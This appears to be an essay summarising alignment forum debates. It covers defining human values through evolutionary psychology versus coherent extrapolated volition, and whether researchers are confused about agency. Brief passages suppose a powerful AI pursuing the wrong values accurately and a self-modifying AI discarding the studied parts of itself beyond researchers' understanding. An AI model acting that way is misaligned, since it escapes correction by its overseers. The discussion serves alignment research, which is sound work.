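*Grounding Value Learning in Evolutionary Psychology* develops a similar idea at greater length. It defines human values as the evolved adaptations of a social species that determine which outcomes humans prefer. An older proposal, *coherent extrapolated volition*, would have an AI work out what people would want if they knew more, thought faster and were more as they wished to be. The evolutionary definition is supposed to be easier to investigate because it makes human values a subject for biology. It ranks only some outcomes. For example, it ranks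 killing everyone as extremely bad, but our evolved preferences have little or no bearing on the geography of Jupiter's moons.

In edge cases, however, the proposal depends on whether a mind evolved rather than on whether it belongs to the human species. A copy of a woman's mind on a computer would still count, despite having no body or DNA, because evolution shaped its motives. An AI that people had designed would not count, however intelligent it was.

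Evolution also gave people a desire for sugar and fat that now makes many of them ill. *Grounding Value Learning* admits that evolutionary psychology doesn't really settle whether an AI should serve that desire or the wish to stay healthy. It suggests that in such cases the AI should discuss with us what we would want if we knew more, which brings back part of the proposal that the evolutionary approach was meant to replace.

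A critic also objected that human values conflict with each other and include ambition and the desire to dominate, so copying them into an AI would not make it safe. The critic added that evolution has given people more loyalty to their own group than concern for humanity, and that it would be simpler to select AI systems for being helpful, as breeders select animals. The reply was that the definition covers only what the great majority of people share, and that the AI should serve human values without having all of them itself. For example, it should respect people's right not to be killed without claiming the same right. This answers the objection about ambition better than the one about group loyalty, which most people may share.

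If the proposal is wrong about what people value, a powerful AI could pursue the wrong target very accurately. Following the proposal would also mean ignoring any wants a designed mind has because of where they came from, even if those wants matter morally.

### A sharp definition or a loose group

People around MIRI often say that we are confused about agency, and argue for delaying AI until mathematicians have made more progress. *We are confused about agency*, a post by a researcher in the field, gives a probability of about 65% that this claim misdescribes what we know. It compares agency with life, which has general principles such as evolution and some machinery that most living things share, but also many different mechanisms and no single secret behind them all. The post recommends working on narrower problems, such as how to build an AI that reliably lets people correct it. It makes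 an exception for Vanessa Kosoy, whose work inspired the idea of the viewpoint agent, and Alexander Appel, because they are so good at working on the general question.

One critic answered that the accepted theory, that agents maximise expected utility, has enough flaws to suggest that a much better one could be found. The critic added that physicists before Einstein could also have said that their equations for space and time worked well and that they should stick to specific problems. The post's writer replied that the theory works well for ideal agents, and that there may be no neat theory of agents with limited computing power. Another participant argued that a good theory of limited agents should approach the theory of ideal ones as computing power increases without limit. The writer accepted this as a requirement for any neat theory, but said it gives no reason to think that one exists.

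Another participant didn't feel confused about what agents are, so somebody asked for a definition and supplied a long list of test cases. The participant answered that agents are a loose group of things that share properties such as learning and planning, and counted a nematode worm, a dog, a human being, the company Amazon and a rocket that steers itself as agents. The participant considered a thermostat a very weak agent or not one at all, ruled out evolution by natural selection, and found it only sometimes useful to call the United Kingdom an agent. On this view, human beings are one clear case among several, and neither the worm nor the rocket has to resemble them to count as an agent.

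Someone objected that our intuitions about agents are hard to make rigorous, and that giving up rigour is a serious loss when the aim is to make AI safe. The participant thought this applied only to safety plans that depend on an exact definition, and didn't much like those plans. In a separate comment, someone asked whether we could rule out that physics itself is an agent, since physicists can describe a ball's flight as the path that minimises a quantity called action. The reply was that any approach to AI safety that gets stuck on this question has deeper problems.

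Another contributor thought people are confused because agents are separate from their surroundings only in our descriptions. A critic gave the example of a chair on a floor. The bonds within the chair are much stronger than any between it and the floor, however we describe them. Similarly, far more information flows within each person's brain than between two people who exchange comments. The contributor answered that we learn even this by modelling the world. But we learn everything else that way too, so this gives no special reason to doubt that agents are separate.

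If those who want a general theory are wrong, they will spend years looking for something that doesn't exist while the narrower problems go unsolved. If their opponents are wrong, researchers may settle for sorting agents into groups, like biologists who thought Linnaeus's classification of species had answered the main questions about life, and the narrower problems might be impossible to solve separately. One participant argued that an AI able to change itself could discard whatever part of it researchers had studied, and that they could only know which parts will last if they had a general understanding of minds.
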